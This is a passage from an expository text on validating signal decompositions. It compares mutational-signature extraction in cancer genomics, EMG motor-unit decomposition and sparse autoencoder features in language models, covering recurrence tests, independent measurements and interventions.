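Cancer researchers have collected far more data on this problem. They sort the single-letter DNA changes in each tumour into 96 classes, defined by the kind of substitution (six options) and the letter on each side of it (four options each, so 6 · 4 · 4 = 96). NMF then approximates the table of counts as a sum of mutational signatures, each a profile over the 96 classes. The supposed source of a signature is a process that damages DNA or fails to repair it, such as exposure to sunlight or a faulty repair gene.

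In *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer* (2020), Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues built the main reference catalogue from 23,829 tumour samples. They analysed three collections separately: 2,780 uniformly processed whole genomes, 1,865 other whole genomes and 19,184 exomes, which cover only the protein-coding parts of the genome. They also extracted signatures from each cancer type alone and from all types together.

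SigProfiler and SignatureAnalyzer are two versions of NMF. SigProfiler repeats the factorization, usually 1,024 times, and a person chooses the number of signatures based on how stable and accurate the solutions are. SignatureAnalyzer infers the number with a Bayesian method. In tumours with few mutations, the two found similar numbers of signatures, 31 with SigProfiler and 35 with SignatureAnalyzer. In the 5.6% of tumours with extremely many mutations, SigProfiler found 13 more and SignatureAnalyzer 25 more. The methods also disagreed about "flat" signatures, which spread their mutations over many classes and have few distinguishing features.

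On 64,400 synthetic tumours with known signatures, both methods recovered the signatures well, and most errors came from choosing the wrong number of signatures. Alexandrov and colleagues concluded that this choice can't be fully automated. They also relied on laboratory evidence, knowledge of DNA repair, and checks that different groupings of tumours gave consistent results. They extracted 67 signatures of single-letter DNA changes and judged 49 of them to be probably biological.

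Their results can be compared with *Mutational Signatures Version 2* (2015), an earlier catalogue from COSMIC, a public database of cancer mutations. It was based on 10,952 exomes and 1,048 whole genomes. All but one of its signatures were found again in 2020, with a median cosine similarity of 0.95 between old and new versions after the team excluded signatures that had split. Different signatures within the old catalogue had a median similarity of only 0.24, so most of these matches are convincing. But old signatures 5 and 16 had a similarity of 0.90 to each other, and for such a pair a score of 0.95 is weak evidence of which one was found again. Both catalogues also used data from the same two large sequencing programmes, so the replication was not fully independent.

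The missing signature, SBS25, came from cell lines grown from chemotherapy-treated Hodgkin lymphomas. The 2020 data contained no primary tumours of that type, so the signature's absence from those data is weak evidence against it.

### Signatures that split as the data grew

A signature may recur for years and still combine several processes. Version 2 had one signature for ultraviolet light, SBS7, which Alexandrov and colleagues separated into four when they had more data. Two consist mainly of C-to-T changes in different sequence contexts and may reflect different kinds of light-induced damage. The other two consist mainly of changes at T.

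Suppose two processes with profiles p and q always cause mutations in a ratio of 2 to 1. Every tumour then contains some multiple of 2p + q, and NMF can find only that combination, just as ICA can't separate two speakers who read in perfect unison. If the ratio varies a little between tumours, a large enough dataset can reveal p and q. The original SBS7 was a repeatable property of the data and came from ultraviolet light, but it combined more than one process.

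The list of known mutational signatures is still growing. *Substitution mutational signatures in whole-genome-sequenced cancers in the UK population* compared 12,222 cancers from the UK's health service with cancers from two independent collections, 18,640 in total, and added 40 single-base substitution signatures. Version 3.6 of COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2026) describes its reference set as neither exhaustive nor final.

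### Recurrent artefacts

COSMIC publishes a standard table of evidence for each signature, including whether it appears with different variant callers (the programs that identify mutations in raw sequencing data), at several sequencing centres, with a different measuring technique and in additional studies. The table below compares COSMIC's entries for SBS8, which has no established cause, and two suspected artefacts, SBS46 and SBS52.

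| Criterion | SBS8 | SBS46 | SBS52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different variant callers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple sequencing centres | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different measuring techniques | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replicated in additional studies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed cause | Unknown | Possible sequencing artefact | Possible sequencing artefact |
| Support | Statistical association with DNA-repair defects | Absent from later data releases | Statistical association with poor-quality samples |

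All three have the same "yes" entries, so the recurrence criteria alone can't distinguish them. SBS46 was common in colorectal cancers in early releases from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large US programme, but absent from later releases. SBS52 occurred in samples that researchers had blacklisted for poor quality. In both cases, the useful evidence linked the signature to a record of how the data had been produced.

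Artefacts can recur because laboratories use similar procedures. The tool *FIREVAT* detects four types of artefact, including one from oxidised DNA and one from tissue preserved in formalin. Data from a new hospital that also preserves tumours in formalin may reproduce the formalin pattern exactly. An analyst should therefore check whether a component varies with the scanner, laboratory, software version or processing date, and look for it in data where these differ.

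Boysen, Alexandrov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating the origins of the mutational signatures in cancer* that some signatures labelled "possible artefacts" may reflect genuine processes that researchers have seen only in one small group of patients. After excluding the suspected artefacts of all mutation types, they counted 146 signatures. Of these, 64 had no known cause, so recurrence was enough to catalogue them but not to identify their sources.

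### Separate data for a language model

Recurrence tests don't require a physical source, so they can be used on sparse autoencoders. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate dataset:

| New data | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New text through the same model | The sample of activations | The model's weights |
| Another seed of the model | The starting weights, and often the order of training | The training text and architecture |
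| Another model family | The architecture, tokenizer and training recipe | Much of the public web text used for training |

Running new text through the same model resembles a second session with the same person. Training a new SAE on that text tests whether a feature depended on the original sample of text. Running the old SAE on it only tests whether the old feature still behaves as expected. Switching to another seed or model family is more like testing another person.

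Researchers compare features across separately trained models by running the same text through both models and correlating the features' activity. They can't compare the features' directions directly, because the two models' coordinates need not correspond. The tokens take the place of the voxels in Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's test.

Their formula for chance correlations shouldn't be copied unchanged, however. It assumes that the components from one person are uncorrelated, and it can underestimate extreme values when the data have heavy tails, as SAE features do to an extreme degree. Suppose two features are each active, at equal strength, on just three of 100,000 tokens. If they share one token by accident, their correlation is about 0.33. Among 32,768 unrelated features this rare, about three would share a token with any given feature. A safer baseline is to shift one model's activity along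 the text and then repeat the whole search for matches. The shift preserves each feature's pattern of activity but breaks its alignment with the other model's features.

### How many features recur across models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each feature in one model with its most correlated feature in another. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no shared keyword among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

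They then tested whether the paired features had a similar geometric arrangement in the two models. Their main score, SVCCA, is the average correlation between weighted combinations of coordinates from each space, chosen to agree as closely as possible across the pairs. Rotating either space doesn't change the score. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.70, against 0.009 when the same features were paired at random. A second score, based on the distances between features within each model, was 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairing.

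These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but they measure only the arrangement of a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues compared only closely related models that share a tokenizer, and agreement varied between groups of features. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 35 emotion features scored 0.60, against 0.12 for random pairings, while 21 country features scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that was not significant.

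*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, each with one to two billion parameters. Because the tokenizers differ, the team cut the text into windows that ended at the same place for all four. They trained a separate SAE with 32,768 features on each model and matched features across models by their correlation. For each matched pair, they counted how many of the 50 text positions where one feature was most active were also among the other's top 50.

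The median overlap was 15 of 50 positions. In a text of 100,000 positions, two unrelated features would share about 0.025 on average, and the best of 32,768 unrelated candidates would typically share only two. Separately trained SAEs therefore find related features in different model families, but the typical match is far from exact.

The team also needed a lot of text to decide that a feature was absent from a model. In a dictionary they trained jointly on all four models, some features appeared to belong to a single model in a sample of 20,000 tokens. In 100,000 tokens, only 22% of those features still appeared to belong to a single model, 36% were shared, and the rest were too rare to classify.

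### When joint training favours agreement

That joint dictionary, SharedSAE, gave a much higher overlap, 37 of 50. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is supposed to mean the same thing in all of them. During training, the code from each model has to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

The 37 therefore measures how well the method works, and is weaker evidence that the models would have had the same features anyway. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, removing the requirement to reconstruct other models cut the overlap from 20 to 10. The 15 of 50 from separate SAEs is the better estimate of independent recurrence.

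Crosscoders, another kind of joint dictionary, have a similar bias. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that the training objective favours features that reduce the error in both models at once. Researchers usually call a crosscoder feature shared if its decoder vectors have similar lengths in the two models, but similar lengths don't establish that the feature does the same thing in each.

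*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applied this rule to a standard model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token. Many features that counted as shared had directions in the two models with a cosine near zero. However, even a perfectly shared feature could have unrelated directions if the models started from separate random weights. Comparing when the features are active would be more informative.

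Ognev and colleagues found somewhat better evidence by freezing their dictionary before introducing a new model, so the new model couldn't affect which features the dictionary contained. They trained SharedSAE on three of the families, then trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The new model's feature activity correlated with that of the others at a median of 0.785, the same as when all four were trained together. But the new encoder was trained to reproduce features already learned from the other three, so the result shows that the new model contains the necessary information, not that a fresh decomposition of it would return the same features.

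Features that respond to the same text may also affect model outputs differently. When the team scored how features influenced each model's output, the scores correlated across models at only 0.48.

### The shared-text objection

Two models may share features simply because they process the same text. Researchers run the same text through both models to compare them, and the models probably also learned from overlapping text. This is less of a problem for the resting brain scans, because the ten people had no common stimulus.

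Features from two models can agree because they are compared on the same text, even if neither model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found single-word features even in models with random weights, so two untrained models could each have a feature for "Tuesday" that is active in exactly the same places in the text.

Ognev and colleagues' results suggest that single words explain only part of the agreement. For a typical feature in SharedSAE, the most common token accounted for 12% of the 50 strongest activations, and fewer than 2% of features responded to a single token. But a transformer with random weights also mixes information from neighbouring words, so these figures don't replace a direct control. The team found almost the same agreement when they repeated their measurements on Wikipedia instead of the original web text. A peculiarity of the original sample is therefore unlikely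 to explain the agreement, but the models' common training text still could.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Suppose two models have a feature for Korean because both learned from Korean text. This supports the source claim (that the feature tracks a property of the text) but not the use claim (that the model relies on the feature).

A researcher can test whether the comparison text alone is enough to make features recur by repeating the entire procedure on copies of both models with random weights, using the same text, dictionary size and matching rule. If the random pair shares a feature as strongly as the trained pair, the feature's recurrence is not evidence of what the models learned.

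Separating the effect of the training text requires new models. A researcher could train two architectures on each of two corpora with different content, then compare all four models on a third text:

| Recurs across architectures on one corpus | Recurs across corpora in one architecture | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Something specific to that corpus |
| No | Yes | Something specific to that architecture |
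| Yes | Yes | A property common to both corpora, or a solution that training tends to reach |
| No | No | A product of one training run, or a feature too rare to match reliably |

Existing model families differ in architecture but share much of their training text, so comparing them can't distinguish the first row from the third. Even in the third row, both corpora might contain the same regularity, such as English grammar. Running an SAE on simple word co-occurrence statistics from each corpus would help test for this. If the feature also appears there, the text alone is enough to explain why it recurs. If it appears only in the trained models, learning has added something that those statistics lack.

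## Checking against an independent measurement

Recurrence tests compare decompositions with one another, so they can miss an error that all of them share. A stricter check uses a second instrument to record the supposed source independently of the decomposition. For the two speakers in the room, the analyst could strap a contact microphone to one speaker's throat and compare its recording with the component. Close agreement would directly support the claim that the component is a genuine source, because the throat microphone picks up one voice regardless of how the algorithm divides the mixture.

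### Two recordings of one motor unit

Muscle researchers have worked out this test in detail. A motor unit is a nerve cell in the spinal cord together with the muscle fibres it drives. Each time the cell fires, its fibres produce an electrical pulse, and electrodes on the skin record the summed pulses of many units. A pulse lasts several milliseconds and has a different shape at each electrode, so the analyst adds time-shifted copies of every channel to return the problem to the form x = As. Algorithms related to ICA then search for sparse sources, since each unit is inactive most of the time, and return a list of firing times for each component.

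To check these lists, researchers also insert electrodes into the muscle, record both signals at once and decompose them separately. The usual score is

rate of agreement = matched firings / (matched + missed + false)

A firing is missed if it appears only in the inside recording, and false if it appears only in the skin component. Suppose the inside recording shows 200 firings and the skin component shows 195, of which 190 match. Then 10 are missed and 5 are false, and the rate of agreement is 190/(190 + 10 + 5), or 92.7%.

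Chen and Zhou (2022), in *Caution Is Necessary for Acceptance of Motor Units With Intermediate Matching*, describe a second score, the matching rate, which is twice the number of matched firings divided by the total number of firings in both lists. Here it is 380/395, or 96.2%. The matching rate is never lower than the rate of agreement, so anyone comparing two studies needs to know which score each one used.

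Chance agreement is very low. Grison, Mendez Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the full potential of high‐density surface EMG*, count two firings as matched only if they are within 0.5 milliseconds of each other. If two unrelated units each fire ten times a second, each firing of one has about a 1% chance of falling that close to a firing of the other. Correcting for delays between the electrodes raises this chance a little, as does any tendency of units to fire together. According to Chen and Zhou, the matching rate of random pairs is usually below 20%.

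An inside electrode often picks up several units, so researchers have to decompose its signal too. Grison and colleagues used the same algorithm for both signals, which makes the two analyses less independent than the two recordings. Random errors are unlikely to coincide to the millisecond, but if the algorithm tends to merge units that fire together, it could make the same mistake in both signals.

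Some other checks use no second instrument. Chen, Holobar and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive FastICA Peel-Off and Convolution Kernel Compensation Demonstrate High Agreement*, ran two algorithms on the same skin recordings. Comparing the results can expose an error in one algorithm but not a fault in the recordings. Hu, Rymer and Suresh (2013), in *Assessment of validity of a high-yield surface electromyogram decomposition*, added small errors to the firing times a decomposition had returned and found that the average pulse shape deteriorated. The original times must therefore have lined up with something in the signal, but a recurring electrical artefact could pass the same check.

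### Results from two people

Grison and colleagues used the test to compare a new algorithm with an established one. The new algorithm adapts its measure of sparsity to each source and subtracts each unit it finds before searching for the next. Two men had three 40-channel electrode arrays implanted in a shin muscle and two 64-channel grids on the skin above it. In contractions at 10 to 70% of maximum force, the new algorithm found an average of 41.6 units in one man and 12.0 in the other, while the established one found 13.7 and 2.1.

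For units that both algorithms found and that also appeared in the recording from inside the muscle, the average rate of agreement with that recording was 97.3% for the new algorithm and 95.0% for the old. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Both rates are high enough to show that these components correspond to real motor units and that their firing times are mostly right. But the comparison leaves out the units that only the new algorithm found, which are its main advantage. Some of those units also matched units recorded inside the muscle, since the new algorithm had more matches overall.

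### Intermediate matches

A score near 0 or 1 is easy to interpret. Chen and Zhou warn about those in between. Four hypothetical cases show how such scores can arise:

| Skin component | Firings in inside recording | Firings in component | Matched | Rate of agreement | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 200 | 195 | 190 | 92.7% | 96.2% |
| Right unit, many errors | 200 | 200 | 124 | 44.9% | 62.0% |
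| Two units merged | 200 | 400 | 200 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Unrelated unit | 200 | 200 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Unrelated units rarely match, so Chen and Zhou argue that an intermediate score almost always means both lists contain the same unit, but at least one has many missed or false firings. The source is real, but the component is a poor record of it. A researcher could reasonably count the unit as present, but shouldn't use the component to study how regularly the unit fires. The merged case is a more serious error, because one component represents two sources.

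The rule for counting units as matched also affects the published average. Chen and Zhou describe a study that required a matching rate of at least 80%, and others that required only 30% or 50% of the firings in each list to match. The merged component in the table would pass the 50% rule. A strict rule removes poor matches before averaging, which guarantees a high average for the remaining units. An average rate of agreement therefore means little without the matching rule and the share of components that passed it.

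When no recording from inside the body is available, Chen and Zhou suggest decomposing the skin signal twice and looking for intermediate matches between the two results. This stability test can expose an unreliable component but can't confirm that a component is a genuine source.

### Neurons with known firing times

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they separate the activity of individual neurons in recordings from brain tissue. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (Magland, Jun and colleagues, 2020) tested ten separation programs on 650 recordings. In some of these, a fine electrode inside or right next to one neuron measured its firing times directly. These times are a cleaner reference than a second decomposition, but they cover only one neuron per recording.

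SpikeForest scores the component that best matches the known neuron and ignores the rest. A program could return that neuron correctly along with 50 spurious units and still get a perfect score. Simulated recordings can reveal spurious units because every firing is known, but they don't fully reproduce real conditions. False firings were generally a bigger problem than missed ones in the paired recordings, but the reverse was often true in the simulations.

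Magland and colleagues also looked for quality measures that predict accuracy without a second electrode. In one simulated dataset, a unit's signal-to-noise ratio was a useful predictor for three of the five programs they examined, but not for the other two. Such a score may therefore need to be checked again for each new program. The same applies to a score validated on one SAE design.

### Sources that the second instrument misses

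Suppose decomposing a recording from the skin yields 40 components, and 10 of them match units recorded by an electrode inside the muscle, with an average agreement of 97%. The other 30 may be real units too far from that electrode to be detected, or they may be false. The 97% applies only to the 10 matched components, so the share of all 40 that are genuine could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

The matched units are also unlikely to be a random sample. *Inferring position of motor units from high-density surface EMG* notes that electrodes inside the muscle identify units close to the electrode. *Larger and Denser*, a study of skin electrode grids, found that smaller and sparser grids mostly missed units that become active at low force, which tend to be small. The comparison includes only units that both instruments can detect, so the published scores come disproportionately from units that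 are easier to detect.

Samples are often small as well. In *Control of motor unit firing during step-like increases in voluntary force*, Hu, Rymer and Suresh (2014) justify their decomposition system by citing an average accuracy of 95%, measured earlier on about 120 units that both recordings identified. In an example from *The control and training of single motor units in isometric tasks*, the two recordings shared only one unit, with agreement above 94%. In *The identification of extensive samples of motor units in human muscles*, Avrillon, Hug and colleagues (2024) identified an average of 129 units per person in the shin muscles of eight people, but inserted an electrode into the muscle of only one.

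Simulations can fill some of the gap. In a simulated muscle with 100 motor units, Grison and colleagues' algorithm found 25.9 on average, with 98.9% agreement. The components it returned were almost all accurate, but it missed most of the units, so a high rate of agreement is no evidence that a list of sources is complete.

### Labels in place of a second electrode

For a language model, the nearest substitute for an independent measurement is a label for whether a text has some property, such as being written in Korean. A label from the person or program that produced the text does not depend on the model's activations or the SAE.

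An analyst can calculate a feature's rate of agreement with a label by counting each token where the feature is active as a firing. Suppose a feature is active on 850 of the 1,000 tokens that start with S and on no others. Its rate of agreement with the label "starts with S" is 85%. The analyst still has to look at the errors, because the 150 missed tokens may be scattered at random or may all be the word "short", as in feature absorption.

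Chance agreement can be much higher for labels than for motor units. Suppose half of all sentences are positive and an unrelated feature is active on a random half. Out of 100 sentences, the feature will be active on about 25 positive ones, miss 25 positive ones and be active on 25 that aren't positive. The rate of agreement is 25 out of 75, or 33%, compared with 0.5% for the unrelated motor unit. The motor unit test is convincing because firings are brief and rare, and few labels have that advantage. Choosing the best of thousands of features raises chance agreement further.

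Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested features against several known concepts at once. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also make two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They then trained several types of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

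Most features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. A single feature was therefore often a selective but incomplete record of its concept, like a motor unit component with many missed firings. One SAE type, trained on the differences between pairs of activations, identified the concepts equally well at every level of correlation, while some other methods got worse once the correlation exceeded about 0.5.

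### Selective features with unselective effects

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether a feature that tracked one concept would also control only that concept. For each concept value, such as "positive sentiment", they took the most correlated feature and set it to five times its highest training value. Classifiers on the model's last layer measured how much the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of every value changed. The selectivity score is

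selectivity = change in the target value / sum of changes in values of other concepts

with all changes counted as positive. The table shows the average selectivity when the correlation between two of the concept values in the training text was 0.1 or 0.9.

| SAE type | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
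| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That total covers about eight other values, so the average side effect is about half as large as the intended one. The best individual features did much better, scoring up to 1.29.

When the team changed two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects. Each feature affected several concepts by itself.

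Part of the problem may be how they chose the features. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues, who found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Five times the maximum is also far outside a feature's normal range. Some side effects may be reasonable, since a model that predicts scientific text might also predict a more neutral tone. Even so, the experiment shows that close agreement with a label isn't enough to predict what changing the feature will do.

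### Why a label is not an inside electrode

An electrode in a muscle records the motor unit itself, but a label such as "positive sentiment" describes the text and would be the same if no model ever read it. The equivalent of such a label in a brain experiment is a list of the pictures the volunteer saw. A component that follows the list responds to the pictures, but we can't tell from the list which cells produced the component or whether the brain used it.

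Agreement with labels can therefore support the source claim for a feature, but not the use claim.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the model may use a variable that nobody has labelled. For example, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves never sees a board, but a researcher can work out every position from the moves and the rules. Board state is a demanding label because the state of a square usually depends on many earlier moves rather than on any single token.

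Suppose a model trained on Othello games represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, but we test it against the more obvious labels, "black" and "white". If a disc stays black for ten moves, the model's variable changes at every move while the label stays the same. Over positions divided equally between the two players' turns, the correlation between them is zero. A perfect "mine" feature would therefore fail a test against "black", although it would pass one against "mine". In OthelloGPT, one such model, simple linear classifiers recovered the board state much better with "mine" and "theirs" as labels.

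Researchers can avoid this guesswork by building the network themselves. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know which variable the network stores at each step and where. The known variable is part of the computation, which makes it much closer to an inside electrode than a text label is. But a compiled network is usually tidier than a trained one, and may keep each variable in its own directions. An SAE's success on such a network is therefore only weak evidence that it will work on a language model, though failure would indicate a serious problem. Planted features in synthetic data, which most SAE designs failed to recover in the tests described earlier, have the same limitation.

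### Networks trained on physical equations

Networks that learn physics equations can be checked against known quantities, even though nobody designed them by hand. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks that take a position x and a time t and learn to solve an equation, such as the heat equation. They trained networks on six equations, then trained SAEs with 512 features on each network's last hidden layer, which has 128 neurons.

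The team calculated the physical quantities separately from the network, using exact formulas or a standard numerical solver. The network's output is a weighted sum of the same activations that the SAE decomposes, so a quantity taken from the output would automatically correlate with some features.

Every equation had at least one feature that correlated well with a physical quantity. The average best correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, and the highest in any run was 0.951. But when the team trained SAEs on the same network with different seeds, the dictionaries hardly matched. The average cosine after one-to-one matching was 0.35, and only 1.5% of features exceeded 0.7. The best of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.27 with a given feature. So a feature that closely follows an independently calculated quantity in one run may not appear in others.

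The correlations may also be less impressive than they look. Patil and colleagues compared them with a baseline that shuffled each quantity across the grid of positions and times. Shuffling a quantity destroys its smoothness, so the baseline understates chance correlations, as with the brain maps discussed earlier. An SAE trained on an untrained copy of the network would be a better baseline.

The highest correlation was with x − 30t, which stays constant for an observer moving with a fast wave, in a network whose solution was wrong by about 95%. Patil and colleagues conclude that the network had learned this basic property of the equation even though it failed to solve it. But if x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, the variance of 30t is 75 and that of x is only 0.33, so x − 30t has a correlation of about −0.998 with time alone. A feature that simply decreased with time would correlate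 with x − 30t almost as strongly, and time is one of the network's two inputs.

The study also measured how concentrated a feature's effect on the solution was. On average, 80% of the effect fell within 32% of the grid for SAE features and 59% for ICA components, but a simpler sparse dictionary came close to the SAE, at 34%. The study's comparison of physically aligned features with other SAE features of similar strength is unclear, because the paper defines a negative difference as favourable to the aligned features but then counts positive differences as successes. By that definition, the aligned features did worse on four of the six equations.

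### Exact access to the model

A muscle researcher needs an electrode inside the muscle because the skin electrodes are noisy, far from the source and few in number. A language model researcher can read every weight and activation exactly and rerun the same input as often as needed. No brain recording allows anything similar. Any variable the model computes with must be a function of numbers the researcher already has. In a sense, there is an inside electrode at every point, so the search for substitutes may seem unnecessary.

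The weights of later layers also provide independent evidence, because a standard SAE learns its directions only from activations at one point in the model. If neurons in the next layer respond to a feature's direction much more strongly than to random directions with the same covariance as the data, this supports the claim that the model uses the feature. In simple cases, the effect of removing a feature follows from the weights alone. The last layer of Patil and colleagues' networks is linear, so removing a feature with strength z and direction d lowers the output by exactly z(w · d), where w holds the output weights. If z is 2 and w · d is 0.3, the output falls by 0.6. For a language model, the researcher has to run the remaining layers, but the result is just as exact.

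This access removes most of the measurement problems that make a second electrode necessary. There are no loose contacts or missing channels, and the researcher can measure the model's activity instead of inferring it. For testing the use claim, this access is better than any tool available for a brain.

Reading every neuron in a language model exactly doesn't show where one variable ends and another begins. A motor unit has a single nerve cell, so the inside electrode records a unit that anatomists had already identified. The numbers in a language model have no such boundaries. In the earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (0.6, 0.8) had two exact codes. Every later neuron has the same value under either code, so exact readings of those neurons can't determine which code is correct.

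The weights can sometimes show whether the model uses a direction. If the next layer has a neuron that responds only when the activation is large along (0.6, 0.8), the model uses the third direction. But another neuron may respond to the first direction, which gives both descriptions some support. A researcher would need to decide what counts as a variable before using the weights to choose between them.

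A language model's weights don't contain a record of the outside world. A researcher can use them to show that a feature affects the next word, but still needs someone who can read the text to confirm that the passage that activated the feature was in Korean.

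## Intervening on the source or on the component

Suppose a component seems to follow the first of the two speakers in the room. If both people tend to pause at the same moments, a component that actually follows the second speaker may also match the signal from the first speaker's throat microphone fairly well. The experimenter can distinguish the two cases by asking the first speaker to stop at random moments and checking whether the component goes quiet.

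Switching the source on and off tests the source claim. To test the use claim, the experimenter changes the component, for example by removing a feature from a language model, and observes the system. Cancer researchers have intervened on sources many times, whereas AI researchers have mostly intervened on components.

### Disabling repair genes

NMF extracts mutational signatures from tumours, whose histories nobody controlled. In *Validating the concept of mutational signatures with isogenic cell models*, Zou, Owusu and colleagues (2018) tested whether faulty repair genes cause some of these signatures. They disabled nine repair genes, one at a time, in a human cell line and grew an edited clone for each gene for a month, or about 36 cell divisions. They then took seven single cells from each culture, grew each into a colony and sequenced its genome. Removing the mutations already present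 in the edited clone left those that had arisen during the month.

Growing cells in a dish also damages DNA. Every colony had roughly 700 to 2,000 new substitutions with a similar background pattern, whichever gene was missing. The team therefore looked for a change in the pattern larger than resampling would produce, and for more mutations than in knockouts whose pattern had not changed. Disabling the gene POLM changed the pattern of short insertions and deletions without increasing their number, so the team did not count it. They did count EXO1 for this class of mutation, although only the number had risen and the pattern was almost identical to the background (cosine 0.97).

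Three of the nine genes produced seven signatures in total. Two consisted of single-letter substitutions, three of short insertions and deletions, and two of larger rearrangements. Without MSH6, substitutions were about four times as frequent as in the background, and their pattern had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with a tumour signature already linked to defects in the same repair pathway. The tumour signature came from factorizing mixtures with NMF, while the laboratory signature came from a subtraction, so an NMF artifact is unlikely to explain the match.

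All seven colonies for a gene descended from one edited cell, so they would have shared any accidental second fault in that cell. Zou and colleagues looked for unintended edits and for new mutations in other repair genes, but found none that could explain the results. The three knockouts with signatures grew the slowest, so extra cell divisions can't have caused their extra mutations.

### Exposing stem cells to 79 agents

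Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, ran a similar experiment with external causes. They treated human stem cells with 77 chemicals and drugs and two kinds of radiation, usually at a dose that cut cell viability by about half. Some chemicals damage DNA only after the body has converted them, so the team tested these with rodent liver enzymes. Control cells received the solvents without the agents, sometimes with the enzymes too. The 35 control colonies averaged about 245 substitutions each, in much the same pattern whatever the solvent.

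The signature of an agent is the difference between the treated and control colonies:

P = (M_treated − M_control) / (N_treated − N_control)

M is the average number of mutations in each class, and N is their total. Suppose there were only three classes, with counts of 100, 100 and 50 in the controls and 150, 400 and 200 after treatment. Subtracting the controls leaves 50, 300 and 150, so the signature is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Without the subtraction, the first class would make up 20% of the profile instead of 10%.

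Before subtracting, Kucab and colleagues required significantly more mutations than in the controls, and a distance between the two average profiles of at least twice the combined spread of the colonies. They then scored the signature's stability as the highest cosine similarity between signatures calculated from individual colonies. This measure is lenient because two colonies that agree are enough to produce a high score, even if a third differs.

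Of the 79 agents, 41 left a substitution signature. The table compares some results from the two studies with signatures from tumours.

| Intervention | Closest tumour signature | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| MSH6 knockout | Defective mismatch repair | 0.91 |
| EXO1 knockout | Signatures 3 and 5, equally close | 0.71 |
| Simulated sunlight | Ultraviolet light | 0.94 |
| Aristolochic acid I, a plant toxin | Aristolochic acid | 0.99 |
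| Six hydrocarbons of a type found in tobacco smoke | Smoking-related lung cancer | 0.84–0.95 |
| Six other repair-gene knockouts | No signature to compare | – |
| 38 other agents | No substitution signature to compare | – |

The match for EXO1 is too weak to identify a tumour signature. Koh, Zou and Nik-Zainal (2020) warn in *Mutational signatures*, a review of such experiments, that even a cosine of 0.8 doesn't imply a close resemblance. EXO1's rearrangement signature was more informative, with a cosine of 0.93 with a breast cancer signature that had no known genetic cause.

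### Missing and misleading signatures

A suspected source may be real even if the intervention leaves no signature. Koh and colleagues explain that other genes can compensate for a missing one, and that badly damaged cells may die before anyone can sequence them. Some repair genes also matter only after a particular kind of damage. For example, disabling a gene that repairs ultraviolet damage has no visible effect on cells not exposed to ultraviolet light.

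The intervention may also differ from what happened in the tumours. Zou and colleagues found no signature after disabling POLE, although mutations in that gene had been linked to a well-known tumour signature. Those mutations impair the gene's proofreading function but leave its other functions working, so disabling the whole gene is a different change.

Researchers had attributed signature 11, which consists mainly of C-to-T changes, to the cancer drug temozolomide because the signature was common in patients who had taken it. But in the stem cells, 78% of the substitutions in the drug's signature were T-to-C changes. This result casts doubt on the attribution but does not refute it. Kucab and colleagues suggest that the stem cells repair the damage behind C-to-T changes more efficiently, so a tumour with weaker repair might still show the original pattern.

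An agent can also produce a signature indirectly. Cells treated with the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil develop signature 17, but so do many tumours never exposed to it, and the pattern can arise in untreated mouse cells. Koh and colleagues think the drug is one of many stresses that force cells into the same adaptation. Unrelated sources can damage DNA in the same way. For example, the signature of aristolochic acid I is nearly identical to the T-to-A part of the signature left by a hydrocarbon from tobacco smoke.

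These experiments can therefore show that a source produces a signature under the tested conditions. To conclude that it did so in a particular patient, a doctor would also need evidence of exposure or of a faulty gene.

### Removing or adding a feature

For language models, the usual experiment changes the component. If x is an activation vector, d a feature's direction and f its strength on this input, the two standard interventions are:

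ablation: x′ = x − fd

steering: x′ = x + αd

Steering adds the feature's direction, scaled by a strength α that the researcher chooses. The later layers then run on the result, x′, and the researcher compares their output with the original output.

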